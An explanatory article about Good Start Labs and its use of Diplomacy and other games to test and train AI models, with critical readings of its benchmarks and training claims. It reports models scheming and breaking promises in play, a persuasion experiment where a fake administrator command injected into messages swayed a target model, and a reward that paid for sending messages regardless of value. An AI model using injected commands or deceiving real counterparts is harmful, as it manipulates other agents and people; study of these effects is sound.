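# Good Start Labs: Alex Duffy's company for testing and training AI with games

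## From a project at Every to a separate company, 2025

Good Start Labs is a New York company that uses games to test AI models and produce training data for them. Alex Duffy and Tyler Marques founded it in 2025, after their version of the board game Diplomacy for language models drew a large online audience and enquiries from AI researchers.

### Diplomacy, harnesses, and testing versus training

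In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe in 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, marked territories that support armies and fleets, and the first player to hold 18 of them wins. Each power starts with three units, except Russia, which starts with four. Every turn begins with negotiation, privately or publicly, and players are free to break their promises. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

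A unit can hold its place, move into a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Each unit has a strength of one and each support adds one, so an army needs one supporter to drive out a lone defender. There are no dice. Players need allies to make progress, but only one player can win, so every ally is also a future target. The founders' version keeps these rules and allows each power up to five messages per round of talks, according to its launch page, Every's *AI Diplomacy*. Players call the game with negotiation "full-press" and the silent version "no-press".

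A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look at a board or move a piece on its own. A harness is software that describes the position in words, sends the description to the model, turns the reply into legal moves and passes them to the program that runs the game. Duffy and Marques found out early that a poor harness can make a capable model look very bad at a game.

Good Start Labs is based on the idea that a game's scores can be used both to test a model and to train it. Testing compares a model's score with those of other models and leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, software scores a model's actions and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In Every's podcast episode *We Taught AI to Play Games* (2025), Duffy called a game "both the evaluation and the training arena in one". The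 2025 Diplomacy project only tested models.

### AI Diplomacy

Before the project, Duffy co-founded AI Camp, where students built working AI products, and was its head of product. He was then vice president of AI at Salt AI, leading researchers in drug discovery, according to AI Engineer's *Alex Duffy*, a conference biography. Inovia's *Alex Duffy*, a profile by an investor in Good Start Labs, says he had also built systems that produced synthetic training data for AI labs. At Every, a media company that also sells software and consulting, he ran AI training for corporate clients. Marques is an engineer with a degree from the University of Waterloo who worked on large data pipelines for manufacturers and co-founded a consulting firm, according to Inovia's *Tyler Marques*.

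Duffy started building in the spring of 2025, inspired by the work of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. After some encouraging replies on X, he brought in Marques, whom he had known for years. Marques built the interface and the servers behind it. Sam Paech, an independent researcher, and Baptiste Alloui-Cros of the University of Oxford also joined.

In the first version, games froze in the middle of a move, and the models issued seemingly random orders, many of them illegal. Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* credits the turnaround to Paech, who asked whether a person could play from the information the models were getting. A person plainly couldn't, because the harness gave the models something close to database queries. The team rewrote everything as ordinary prose about who controlled what, which territories touched and which moves mattered, then added notes on each power's relations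 with the others.

Every launched AI Diplomacy on 5 June 2025, with open code, a live stream on Twitch and 18 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. By Every's count, over 60,000 people read the accompanying article and almost 50,000 watched the stream. The team ran dozens of games, each lasting up to 36 hours, according to a newsletter that ElevenReader reposted.

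People remembered how differently the models played. OpenAI's o3 won many of the games. Duffy described it as building coalitions, scheming, and cutting down any power that grew too strong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also won, mostly through competent execution. Anthropic's Claude models won no games. They kept pushing for a draw, although their instructions ruled one out, and *AI Diplomacy*, Every's launch post on Product Hunt, reported that Claude 4 Opus would not betray anyone even when it was losing. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, began one game by threatening, unprompted, to burn a rival's ships in the Black Sea. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* noted that R1's manner changed with the country it played. Duffy said that R1 also did well, at about a hundredth of o3's cost.

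These are impressions from a few dozen games in which 18 models rotated through seven countries, and individual games of Diplomacy vary a lot. AI Engineer's biography sensibly warns that the results reflect particular game conditions, not fixed personalities. Every's subtitle for the launch article went too far in saying that the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". Nobody had trained the models for these games, and Gemini's wins did not fit the pattern.

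### The harness paper

The team then set up a more controlled comparison and released it in August 2025 as a preprint, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025). The preprint listed Good Start Labs as the affiliation of Duffy and Marques two months before the company's public announcement. AAAI, a large AI conference, published the final version in March 2026 in its special track on AI alignment (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026).

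Meta's Cicero had reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022, but Meta had to train it on records of human games and attach a separate planning system. The new harness let an ordinary chat model play full-press Diplomacy with no extra training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) ran complete games with 24-billion-parameter models, small enough for a good home computer, for about $1 per game.

Most of the work went into describing the board. For an Italian army in Venice, the text lists the adjacent territories and any units in them, the route to the nearest enemy, and the closest supply centres Italy does not own. The model also receives its current goals, a rating of every other power on a five-step scale from Enemy to Ally, its private diary, and a list of legal moves. If the model takes longer than 30 seconds or returns an invalid order, the harness tries again and, if that fails, substitutes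 a hold.

For the benchmark, the model under test always played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. It played 20 games, each of which stopped in 1925 at the latest. The score was:

Game score = year survived to + supply centres held + (for a winner) years left before 1925

The published figures imply that years count from 1900. A France that kept only its three starting centres until 1925 would score 25 + 3 = 28, and one that won in 1920 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. In the preprint's table of twelve models, o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 40.6. Google's small Gemma 3 came last with 29.4, only 1.4 points more than France would score by keeping its starting centres.

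Larger models generally played better, as Duffy and colleagues conclude, but Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored above a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The top six scores lie between 38.1 and 41.2, with margins of error of about three points each, so the test cannot rank those six. At 20 games a model, the benchmark does little more than separate weak models from strong ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes on chatbot replies. Running the benchmark cost from $15 for a small model to $250 for o3.

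The other powers stayed on good terms with o3 even as it grew, and the team suspected that these relationships kept o3 from taking its allies' territory. When they reran the contest without negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 rose from 0.65 points, which is indistinguishable from chance, to 3.1.

Changing the prompts had the largest effects. By default, models tended to hold, which captures nothing. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, held with 58.9% of its orders at first. The team rewrote the instructions three times, ending with a version in capitals about how holding never wins, and the rate fell to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. Ten games with each prompt is a small sample, though a gap that wide would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like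 Athletes in an Arena* presents this as coaching. It is also a reason for caution about the scores, because each one measures a model together with a prompt. The team used plainer prompts for the benchmark to avoid biasing it, but even the standard prompt told each power to expand aggressively.

Playing whole games to find such things out is expensive, so the paper introduces a method called Critical State Analysis, which freezes one moment of a game, changes one thing, and replays that single phase between 30 and 120 times. This takes about one eightieth of the text processing that full games would need, and an experiment with 120 replays costs less than $10. With Devstral-Small in every seat, the model gave more successful orders when the prompt repeated the legal moves in a short list, when it included worked examples of support orders, and when it left out the orders of earlier turns,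 which models tended to copy. A replayed moment shows whether an order or a message worked, but not whether it would have helped to win the game.

They used the same method to study persuasion. In a position from 1920, every other power had labelled Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one phase of talks to improve those labels, using an assigned tactic: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy or to fairness, or a fake administrator's command pasted into the message. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, and any move away from "Enemy" counted as a success. The fake command worked 31% of the time and lies 11%. Apologies also did clearly better than reason, empathy or fairness. Duffy and colleagues find this worrying for systems in which AI models deal with one another. However, the experiment used a single small target model, and it measured the label that model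 wrote down afterwards, not whether its armies stopped attacking.

The figures on broken promises require the most caution. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified promises in the messages of the model playing France and compared them with that model's next orders. Over eight games per model, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Models broke 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 66 to 76% of their promises of support. The paper interprets this difference as an emergent understanding of strategic trade-offs, since staying neutral means giving up less than providing support.

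Some of these betrayals were probably botched orders, because GPT-4o was instructed to count a failure to act as a broken promise. Support orders are hard to write correctly, and the standard prompt in the preprint listed legal supports only for a power's own units, so a model that had promised to help an ally had to work out the order unaided. The check on GPT-4o's judgement was also limited. The team compared three settings of the same model on 50 messages, and the settings agreed 84% of the time.

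The preprint also describes two games in which Kimi-K2 behaved in opposite ways. As France, it bullied Italy, played by Devstral-Small, into concessions and then invaded anyway. As Turkey, facing Russia, played by o3, it gave up Constantinople when it could have defended it, and after its defeat it passed intelligence to the winner. The authors suggest that the model was sizing up its opponents, but this is only a hypothesis, since it rests on one game of each kind and Kimi-K2 played a different country in each.

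### The company and its backers

Every announced the separation on 15 October 2025. Good Start Labs raised $3.6 million from the venture firms General Catalyst and Inovia, Every itself, and individual investors at AI labs such as Google DeepMind, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025). On the podcast, Duffy also listed as investors Ben Feder, a former chief executive of the games publisher Take-Two Interactive, and Timothy Chen of Essence VC.

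Sources differ on what to call the round. Inovia's *About Good Start Labs* describes a pre-seed round that Inovia co-led two months after first meeting the founders. Inovia's jobs board page, *Good Start Labs*, and the startups.gallery directory entry of the same name both give the stage as seed. Both terms are used loosely for a company's first outside money, and nothing suggests that "seed" refers to a second round. Inovia puts the headquarters in Brooklyn, with an office in Toronto. The name comes from Duffy's view that games are a good start, as practice for life, but no place to get stuck.

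At the time of the announcement, Good Start Labs planned to continue with Diplomacy, under the name Diplomacy Arena, and to add a humour leaderboard, LOL Arena, with the party game Bad Cards as the first partner.

Every incubated Good Start Labs, invested in it, and remains its "investor, advisor, and shareholder", according to Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper. Every had done this once before, with the writing tool Lex, which raised $2.75 million from True Ventures. Every also publishes Playtesting, a column Duffy has written since November 2025. The first instalment mentioned that Every had incubated his company.

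The audience figures, the stories about the models and the account of the funding come mostly from people who gain if Good Start Labs does well. Outside coverage, such as Lacort and Alfaro's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game*, largely retold Duffy's own account. The harness paper is better evidence because its code and data are public, so outsiders can rerun the games. But it is also the founders' work, and OpenAI and Cohere, which both had models in the study, donated computing credits. According to the paper, these donors had no say in the design or the analysis.

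### The argument for games

Duffy begins his case by arguing that benchmarks with fixed questions go stale, because developers train towards them until scores approach the maximum and the tests no longer distinguish between models. His launch article said that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had recently retired its popular leaderboard for this reason. Shipper compared the problem to teaching to the SAT. Duffy thinks developers will always train towards tests and does not mind, but he would like the tests to measure things that matter to people, such as whether a model keeps its promises under pressure.

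A game against live opponents stays useful as a test for longer, because the right move depends on what six other players are about to do. This is a good argument for Diplomacy but a weaker one for the benchmark in the harness paper, where the country, opponents and prompts stay the same. With enough effort, a developer could train a model to play France and beat six copies of Devstral-Small.

The second part of the case is a shortage of data. Duffy (2025), in *AI Ran Out of Internet. Now It’s Learning by Playing Games Again*, argues that AI developers have already used the public text on the internet and that good new material will take years to accumulate. Models are therefore excellent at tasks with plentiful examples but poor at those with few, a pattern that people in the field call the jagged frontier. Games can supply the missing examples. A designer can build a negotiation, a crisis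 or a portfolio to manage, let the model act, score the result by rule, and train the model on its best attempts. Duffy's precedent is DeepSeek's R1, which improved by attempting mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

He attributes the court cases that AI models made up, which got lawyers into trouble, to gaps in the data. But court opinions are public and plentiful, so a shortage of examples is an odd explanation. His general point about scored practice doesn't depend on this example.

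Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks the model did not train on, matters far more. Duffy concedes that the famous game-playing machines never showed it, since Deep Blue could play only chess and AlphaGo only Go. He expects language models to be different because they can follow instructions and apply knowledge across subjects. If he is wrong, training a model on Diplomacy will improve it only at Diplomacy, and few customers will pay for that. The company began publishing its own training experiments on transfer in December 2025.

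Inovia sums up the mission by saying the company "aligns AI through entertainment", and Good Start Labs' *AI Research Through Gaming* uses nearly the same phrase. In safety research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, with particular concern for systems that deceive people or escape their control. Inovia uses the word in a milder sense, for AI tools "better aligned with human tastes and values", which millions of players would reveal through their choices in games. Duffy's column similarly describes aligned AI as AI that does what people need, when they need it. A model that has learned which jokes people like is aligned in this milder sense, but it could still deceive people or escape their control.

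Diplomacy comes closer to the safety researchers' concern, because lying can help a model win. On the podcast, Shipper asked what a developer can learn about trustworthiness from a game that rewards deceit. Duffy answered that the developer can change the rewards. The developer could tell the model never to lie, have software compare its messages with its orders, and use the game to reinforce honest play. Shipper then asked whether honesty learned this way would carry over outside the game. Duffy had only an intuition. Large models seem to form a single concept of, say, "large" across all the languages they know, and he thought lessons from a game might spread similarly.

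## Leaderboards and tournaments, from October 2025

Some scores from Good Start Labs' first two games, Diplomacy and Bad Cards, are public. The company planned a tournament for people who write prompts but postponed it at least once. It is unclear whether the tournament took place.

### LOL Arena

Duffy told Every's podcast that he picks games to target models' weaknesses, such as humour. He had not yet decided whether people would play with the models, play against them, or write prompts for them and vote on the jokes. He found a partner in Bad Cards, a game that runs on the chat platform Discord. F4 Fund's profile, *Bad Cards*, lists AI partnerships and in-game advertising among the game's sources of income.

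A round starts with a prompt, such as "What's the secret ingredient in Grandma's cookies?" Players submit competing answers, and one judge picks the funniest. Someone else judges the next round.

In these rounds, Good Start Labs' agents play alongside people, choosing punchlines and learning from the response. The company also uses the rounds to test models' taste, comparing the answer a model picks as funniest with the one people preferred. The only published score is for taste. In November 2025 Duffy wrote that the best model, Grok 4 Fast from Elon Musk's xAI, picked the people's favourite 47% of the time. Every had announced LOL Arena as a leaderboard of the funniest models, but this score measures how well a model recognises a good joke, which is a different skill from making one.

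Grok 4 Fast's 47% is hard to interpret because neither Duffy nor Every has said how many answers there were in a round. A model choosing at random would be right 33% of the time with three answers, 20% with five and 10% with ten, so Grok 4 Fast's margin over chance would be 14 points with three answers and 37 with ten.

A score of 47% may leave less room to grow than Duffy thought, because people disagree about jokes and no model could match every judge. Suppose a round has five answers, and half of all judges would pick the first, a fifth the second, and a tenth each of the others. A model given these exact proportions would do best by always choosing the first answer, and it would still match the judge in only 50% of rounds, so 47% would be close to the best possible score. A person going by their own taste would match the judge 32% of the time. The company could find the real limit by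 having several people judge the same rounds.

The number of rounds Grok 4 Fast judged also matters, but Duffy did not mention it. The margin of error would be about ten points either way with 100 rounds and about one point with 10,000.

No later score seems to be public. *Bad Cards*, a June 2026 entry in Codesota's catalogue of training environments, classes the game as a dataset rather than a leaderboard and lists no models.

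Reported figures for Bad Cards' audience differ. Every wrote in its October 2025 announcement that the game had "millions of monthly players". A month later, Duffy put the number at 1 million a month. In February 2026, his *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* reported that the company's agents had played hundreds of thousands of rounds alongside 2 million real users. Duffy's monthly figure is lower than Every's, but it is compatible with the 2 million if that is a running total.

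Also, probably fewer than 2 million people regularly played with an agent. If agents had joined 500,000 rounds with four people in each, each of the 2 million users would have played with an agent only once on average. The number of rounds is a better indication of how much data the company has.

Duffy says these data show that people's sense of humour changes over time, though he has not published the evidence. If he is right, a model's score would need regular updating. Every hoped the data would help with products such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but the players chose a game that rewards outrageous answers, and Sora's viewers may laugh at different things.

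### Diplomacy Arena

Every announced three leaderboards for Diplomacy Arena. Performance ranks models by how well they win, Betrayal by how they turn on allies to get ahead, and Prompt Impact by how much a prompt changes their behaviour. The announcement did not include a formula for any of them.

For Performance, the most complete public scores are in Codesota's *Diplomacy Arena*, as of June 2026:

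| Model | Developer | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 60% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 58% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 55% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | OpenAI | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 53% |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot | 53% |
| Hermes 4 405B | Nous Research | 49% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 45% |
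| GPT-OSS-120b | OpenAI | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 38% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 33% |
| AFM-4.5B | Arcee | 31% |

Codesota does not explain what the percentages measure. They are unlikely to be plain win rates. Seven equally good players would each win at most one game in seven (14%), and it would be odd for a model as small as AFM-4.5B to win more than twice that often unless its opponents were very weak. A points score converted to a percentage seems more likely.

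Codesota, which also builds private training environments for clients, ranks Diplomacy Arena seventh for how well it separates models, because 29 points separate first place from last. Most of that gap is among the weaker models; the top nine are within seven points of each other, and Codesota gives no margins of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap and fast model, ties with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best at the time. Either Diplomacy rewards something other than general ability, or the differences at the top are mostly noise.

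These scores are also old. The newest models in the table, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, and there seem to be no public Performance scores for later models.

Betrayal is harder to define than winning. A leaderboard could count broken promises or calculate the share of promises broken, and the two can give opposite rankings. A model that breaks five of ten promises has a worse rate than one that breaks twenty of a hundred, but the second has broken four times as many. The harness paper used the share, which included botched orders as well as lies. The models' private diaries could help separate the two. On the podcast, Duffy described models that promised support after writing in their diaries that they would not give it. Counting only those cases would measure deliberate deceit much better, though it would miss lies that a model had not recorded in its diary.

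He named o3 and Llama 4 among the biggest schemers. Llama 4 Maverick is third from the bottom in Codesota's table, so scheming alone evidently does not win games. A high Betrayal score also would not show that a model would deceive its users, because Diplomacy players expect each other to lie.

Prompt Impact grew out of Duffy's essay on coaching models, which Every published on 15 August 2025. Duffy had just tested OpenAI's new GPT-5, which was easy to beat until he told it to play aggressively and then became a serious contender. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played well with the ordinary prompt. He concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 suits people in a hurry, while GPT-5 suits those with time to craft a prompt.

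The evidence was a chart of 20 games in which each model played France against weaker opponents, with basic and aggressive prompts. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 that can read a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) at once did best with the basic prompt, and o3 led overall. Claude was less steady than the essay suggests. A reader commenting on Every's site noticed that the aggressive prompt seemed to raise Claude's average and best scores but also to make its results vary far more from game to game.

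On the podcast two months later, Duffy said that GPT-5 had gained more from the aggressive prompts than any other model. With minimal reasoning, a setting that limits how much the model thinks before it answers, it had been very low on the leaderboard with the basic prompt and had "jumped all the way up" with the aggressive one. Codesota's table uses the best public result for each model, so its 54% for GPT-5 may come from the aggressive prompt.

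A model with a large Prompt Impact can still be the weaker player. If one model's score rises from 30 to 50 with a better prompt and another's rises from 55 to 58, the first improves more, but the second is better with either prompt. A model that starts near the top also has less room to improve. A leaderboard that showed both scores would be more useful than one that showed only the difference.

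Duffy's essay also reported that Claude Sonnet 4 got through its turns quickly. According to the essay, as the board filled with units, smaller models made many more mistakes in their orders while o3 made hardly any more, which is useful to know about a model that must keep track of a complicated task.

He also found that most models labelled more rivals as enemies as they gained territory, and he described these models as drunk with power. Claude 4 Opus was the exception and grew friendlier. The other models may have been right to see more enemies, though, because Diplomacy players have good reason to gang up on the leader.

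### How much the scores depend on the setup

All these rankings arguably reflect the company's choices as much as the models, and Duffy largely agrees. On the podcast he said a designer has to decide how to describe the board, which tools to provide (such as the diary), and how to word the prompt. He said each decision has endless options, so no setup is ever the best possible, and what works best may differ from model to model. The choice of opponents also affects the rankings.

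The usual reply is to play many games and give every model the same prompt. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, which matters a great deal here because Duffy and colleagues found that the game's results vary widely. Playing four times as many games halves the margin of error. On the harness paper's benchmark, playing 80 games instead of 20 would cut the margin from about three points to one and a half, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for o3.

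But repetition cannot remove a bias that is present in every game. If the basic prompt suits Claude, playing a thousand games will only measure Claude's advantage more precisely. GPT-5's jump shows that this is a practical problem. Giving every model the same prompt is fair in one sense, but it favours the models that prompt suits. On the podcast, Shipper suggested instead giving each model an expert who knows how to prompt it and comparing the best results. That would cost more, and the ranking would depend partly on the experts. Testing each model with several prompts, countries and sets of opponents is probably the best compromise, and Prompt Impact is a step towards it.

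Even then, the ranking would hold only for Diplomacy. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* describes a large international competition between AI negotiators, in which warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. Good Start Labs got its best results by telling models to be aggressive. Both findings can be true because Diplomacy has only one winner, while in many negotiations both sides gain from a deal and a ruthless player may end up without one. A company choosing a model to negotiate with suppliers should therefore put little weight on the model's Diplomacy score.

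### Battle of the Bots

Good Start Labs planned to bring in expert prompters through Battle of the Bots, a tournament in which people write the instructions for agents that play Diplomacy. In his August 2025 essay, Duffy announced it for September, with $1,000 for the winner and $100 for whoever referred the winner.

On the podcast released in mid-October, Duffy described the tournament as upcoming, though he said it might have just happened by the time the episode came out. People had to apply for an invitation. He expected Diplomacy champions, International Mathematical Olympiad winners and YouTubers who cover AI to take part. Each would lock in a set of prompts, and the agent would then negotiate and fight on their behalf.

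Duffy wanted to know who would do best: an expert in Diplomacy, a skilled prompt writer, or a "jailbreaker", who tries to trick models into ignoring their instructions. A jailbreaker might have an agent send its enemies a fake administrator command to treat it as an ally. This trick had already worked on a small model in the harness paper, and according to MIT Sloan, planting commands in messages could be highly effective in its competition too.

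In November, Duffy wrote that Battle of the Bots would take place in January 2026, which suggests that there had been no autumn event. His February 3 essay discussed Diplomacy and Bad Cards but did not mention the tournament. As of March 2026, Good Start Labs advertised tournaments that people could join through prompts, but did not name any it had held. No list of entrants, result or winner seems to be public, so it is unclear whether Battle of the Bots took place.

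If it did, the result would be hard to interpret without more detail. Duffy did not say whether all entrants would use the same model. If they chose their own, a win could reflect the model rather than the prompt. He also did not say how many games they would play, and one game of Diplomacy would be a poor way to find the best of seven prompters.

The only public event that clearly took place is the Twitch stream in June 2025, before the company launched. Anyone can use the open code for AI Diplomacy to hold a tournament, and GitHub users had copied it to their own accounts 88 times by March 2026.

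## Training models on games, December 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 Good Start Labs, which had been testing models on Diplomacy, trained one on the game. Two months later Duffy wrote that training on Diplomacy had made a model better at customer support, and a later experiment with a railway game suggested a similar effect. The December run is the easiest to examine because the company put the trained model online with a technical summary, *Diplomacy RL*.

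### The December 2025 run

The company started from Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Adjusting all of them is expensive, so the team used LoRA, a method that leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small add-on. For example, a table in the model with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds nearly 17 million numbers. A LoRA of the size used here trains two smaller tables, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together, the two smaller tables hold about 262,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as the original table.

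The team decided which way to change them using GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. The model plays from the same starting position 16 times, and software subtracts the group's average reward from each game's reward. If the average is 4 points, the choices in a game worth 6 become more likely and those in a game worth 3 become less likely. Each update used eight groups, or 128 games.

The model always played France, against six copies of Grok 4 Fast that did not learn during the run. It acted through twelve tools, which let it submit orders, send and read messages, look up legal moves, keep a diary and consult the rulebook. Each game stopped after ten phases. A year of Diplomacy has two rounds of movement and one of building or disbanding units, plus retreats when needed, so ten phases cover about three years. Hardly anyone could reach 18 centres in that time, and the reward paid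 for territory along the way instead:

Reward per phase = 1.0 × centres gained or lost + 0.2 × (centres held − 3) + 0.02 × messages sent in a movement phase

There were also penalties of 0.05 for each message in a retreat or build phase, 0.1 for a malformed tool call, and 0.5 for letting the record of a game exceed its 32,000-token limit.

If France goes from three centres to four in a movement phase and sends five messages, it earns 1.3: 1.0 for the capture, 0.2 for holding one more centre than it started with, and 0.1 for the messages. If it keeps the centre, it earns another 0.2 in every later phase.

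Developers reward models for small steps like these because a model learns nothing from a reward it never receives. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments, had this problem when it rewarded a model only for completing office tasks perfectly. With four attempts at each task, only 16.8% of the tasks produced any reward. Partial credit raised the share to 82.7%.

The Diplomacy run lasted 95 hours and took in 3,184 games over 25 updates. Good Start Labs numbers the first update 0:

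| Update | Reward per game | Centres | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 140 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 |
| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 181 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 |

The reward more than tripled, but France gained less than one extra centre. France can easily reach two neutral centres, Spain and Portugal, and a competent human player usually takes both in the first year, bringing France's total to five. If the table shows centres at the end of a game, the trained model still had slightly fewer than five after about three years. It may mostly have learned to take Spain and Portugal, which nobody else was in a position to take.

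Some of the remaining improvement probably came from the model sending more messages. France can earn at most 3 points over ten phases from a centre it captures and keeps: 1.0 for the capture and 0.2 in each phase. If France captured centres no faster at the end of training than at the start, an extra 0.94 centres would account for at most 2.8 of the 4.8 points gained, leaving at least 2 points from other sources. The model also took 104 more turns per game, where a turn is one step in which it writes something or uses a tool. If it sent one message in a movement phase on each extra turn, the message bonus would add 2.1 points, about two-fifths of the whole gain.

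The second half of the run looks worse by this calculation. Between updates 12 and 24, France's average rose by only 0.19 centres, while the reward rose by 1.01. The number of turns rose by 51, and 51 messages would earn a reward of 1.02.

These are estimates. Fewer malformed tool calls or earlier captures could explain part of the gain, and the extra messages may have helped France win territory. Repeating the training without the message bonus would show how much the bonus contributed. Under this formula, an empty message earns as much as a useful one. In Duffy's February article, Rachel Braun, a producer at Every, told him that "you become good at whatever the system rewards", which here includes sending messages as well as playing well.

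The run stopped at 25 of 240 planned updates, and the summary does not explain why. At the same speed, the full run would have taken 38 days. The run also had no held-out evaluator, a separate test on games outside the training. Good Start Labs describes its numbers as "training reward, not a benchmark". The numbers show that the model got better at earning points as France against Grok 4 Fast. It is unknown whether it would play better as Turkey or against opponents that negotiate differently.

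### The claim of transfer to customer support

Duffy made a much larger claim in a February 2026 article. Duffy reported that after the company trained Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, the model improved by over 10 percent on other games, such as the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. The model also did better on two tests of practical work: Tau2, which tests customer support conversations, and IBM's AssetOpsBench, which tests industrial jobs such as monitoring and maintaining equipment.

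The 10 percent improvement is the only numerical result in the article's text, and it is ambiguous. It could mean, for example, a rise from 50% of puzzles solved to 55%, or from 50% to 60%. The text doesn't include starting scores, margins of error or the number of training runs, so a reader can't tell whether the gain was due to chance.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. The caption to the article's graph refers to significant improvement on "certain benchmarks unrelated to gameplay", but doesn't say how many benchmarks the company tried. Scores vary by chance, so a team that tries ten benchmarks and reports the two best results will often show improvement even if training had no effect.

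The downloadable model may be the one in the article. Both started from Qwen3-235B, and 3,184 games would fit "thousands of rounds". But neither the article nor the technical summary connects them, and the company may have trained other versions. If they are the same model, outsiders could check the claim fairly easily by running Qwen3-235B on Tau2 with and without the add-on. Repeating the training would be harder. The summary cites a particular version of the company's environment code, but that code was not among the three public repositories on Good Start Labs' GitHub page in March 2026.

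Even if the gains are real, it is unclear what carried over. Duffy argues that Diplomacy trains a model to track context, cope with shifting priorities and communicate strategically, and that customer support needs the same abilities. He compares this to a colleague who learned how to time the dishes in a meal from playing the video game StarCraft.

Another possible explanation is that the model got better at using tools over many steps, which Tau2 and AssetOpsBench both test, without learning anything about alliances. In the December run, it practised calling tools correctly, reading the results and carrying on for more than a hundred turns, and it lost points for malformed calls. To check, the company could train a second copy with the same tools on a task that involves no strategy, such as looking up and reporting positions on the board. If that copy improved just as much on Tau2, Diplomacy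 itself would explain little of the gain.

### The railway game 1830

Good Start Labs' next published experiment used *1830: The Game of Railroads and Robber Barons*. In this 1986 board game, two to six players run railway companies and trade their shares, according to Wikipedia. A game takes four to six hours. Like Diplomacy, *1830* has no dice, so a program can work out the exact result of every move.

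NerdHeadz's *Game Training Transfer to Real-World AI Work* (September 2026), a blog post by a software agency, describes how Good Start Labs trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the game in two ways. In the single-turn version, the model received a position and picked a move. In the agentic version, it used tools, explored the position and adapted over many steps. Good Start Labs then tested the model on Finance-Agent, a financial research benchmark in which a model queries a database, reasons about the data, writes functions and calculates answers.

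Both versions made the model better at 1830, but only the agentic one also raised its score on Finance-Agent. This comparison makes the result more informative than the February claim. The single-turn version apparently didn't help with financial research, which suggests that knowledge of shares and railways wasn't enough and that the useful part was practice at working through a problem with tools.

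This supports Good Start Labs' value as a designer of training environments, but it does less to support the argument that games are special. A simulated office or a database full of puzzles can also give a model many steps and a set of tools. The experiment compared two ways of presenting one game, so it cannot show whether a game works better than other material. NerdHeadz, which sells AI development, overstates the evidence when it claims that "game-trained AI models are beating traditionally trained ones on real tasks".

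AI Engineer's biography of Duffy gives neither the scores before and after training nor the number of training runs. A reader would also need both to judge how large and reliable the gain was. The biography describes "apparent improvements" in research on corporate filings and calls the work an early investigation, "not proof of universal transfer", which seems about right.

### Corecraft, a simulated office

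The Surge AI study *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* offers fuller evidence of transfer. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in Corecraft, a simulated customer support department at an invented computer parts shop. The simulation contains more than 2,500 linked records, such as customers, orders and warranties, and 23 tools for working with them. A task might require the model to check whether the parts in an order fit together, suggest a replacement and work out the new price.

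Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and a language model marked the answers against it. The reward was the share of items that the answer satisfied. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters. They used GRPO, as Good Start Labs did, with 16 attempts at each task. They trained the model on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 150 others, where the share of perfect answers rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

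They then tested the model outside Corecraft:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Making one tool call | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Making several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Tau2, retail part | Customer support for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain on Tau2 is the least surprising, since the model had trained on customer support for a shop. Toolathlon is less like the training, with tasks such as grading students' assignments and managing servers. Mehta and colleagues ran all 108 of its tasks three times. The original model's score varied by about 2 points between runs and the trained model's by less than 1, so a gain of nearly 7 points is unlikely to be luck. The trained model solved 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 for the original. It also took more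 turns per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9, much as the Diplomacy model took more turns per game. This kind of training may teach persistence.

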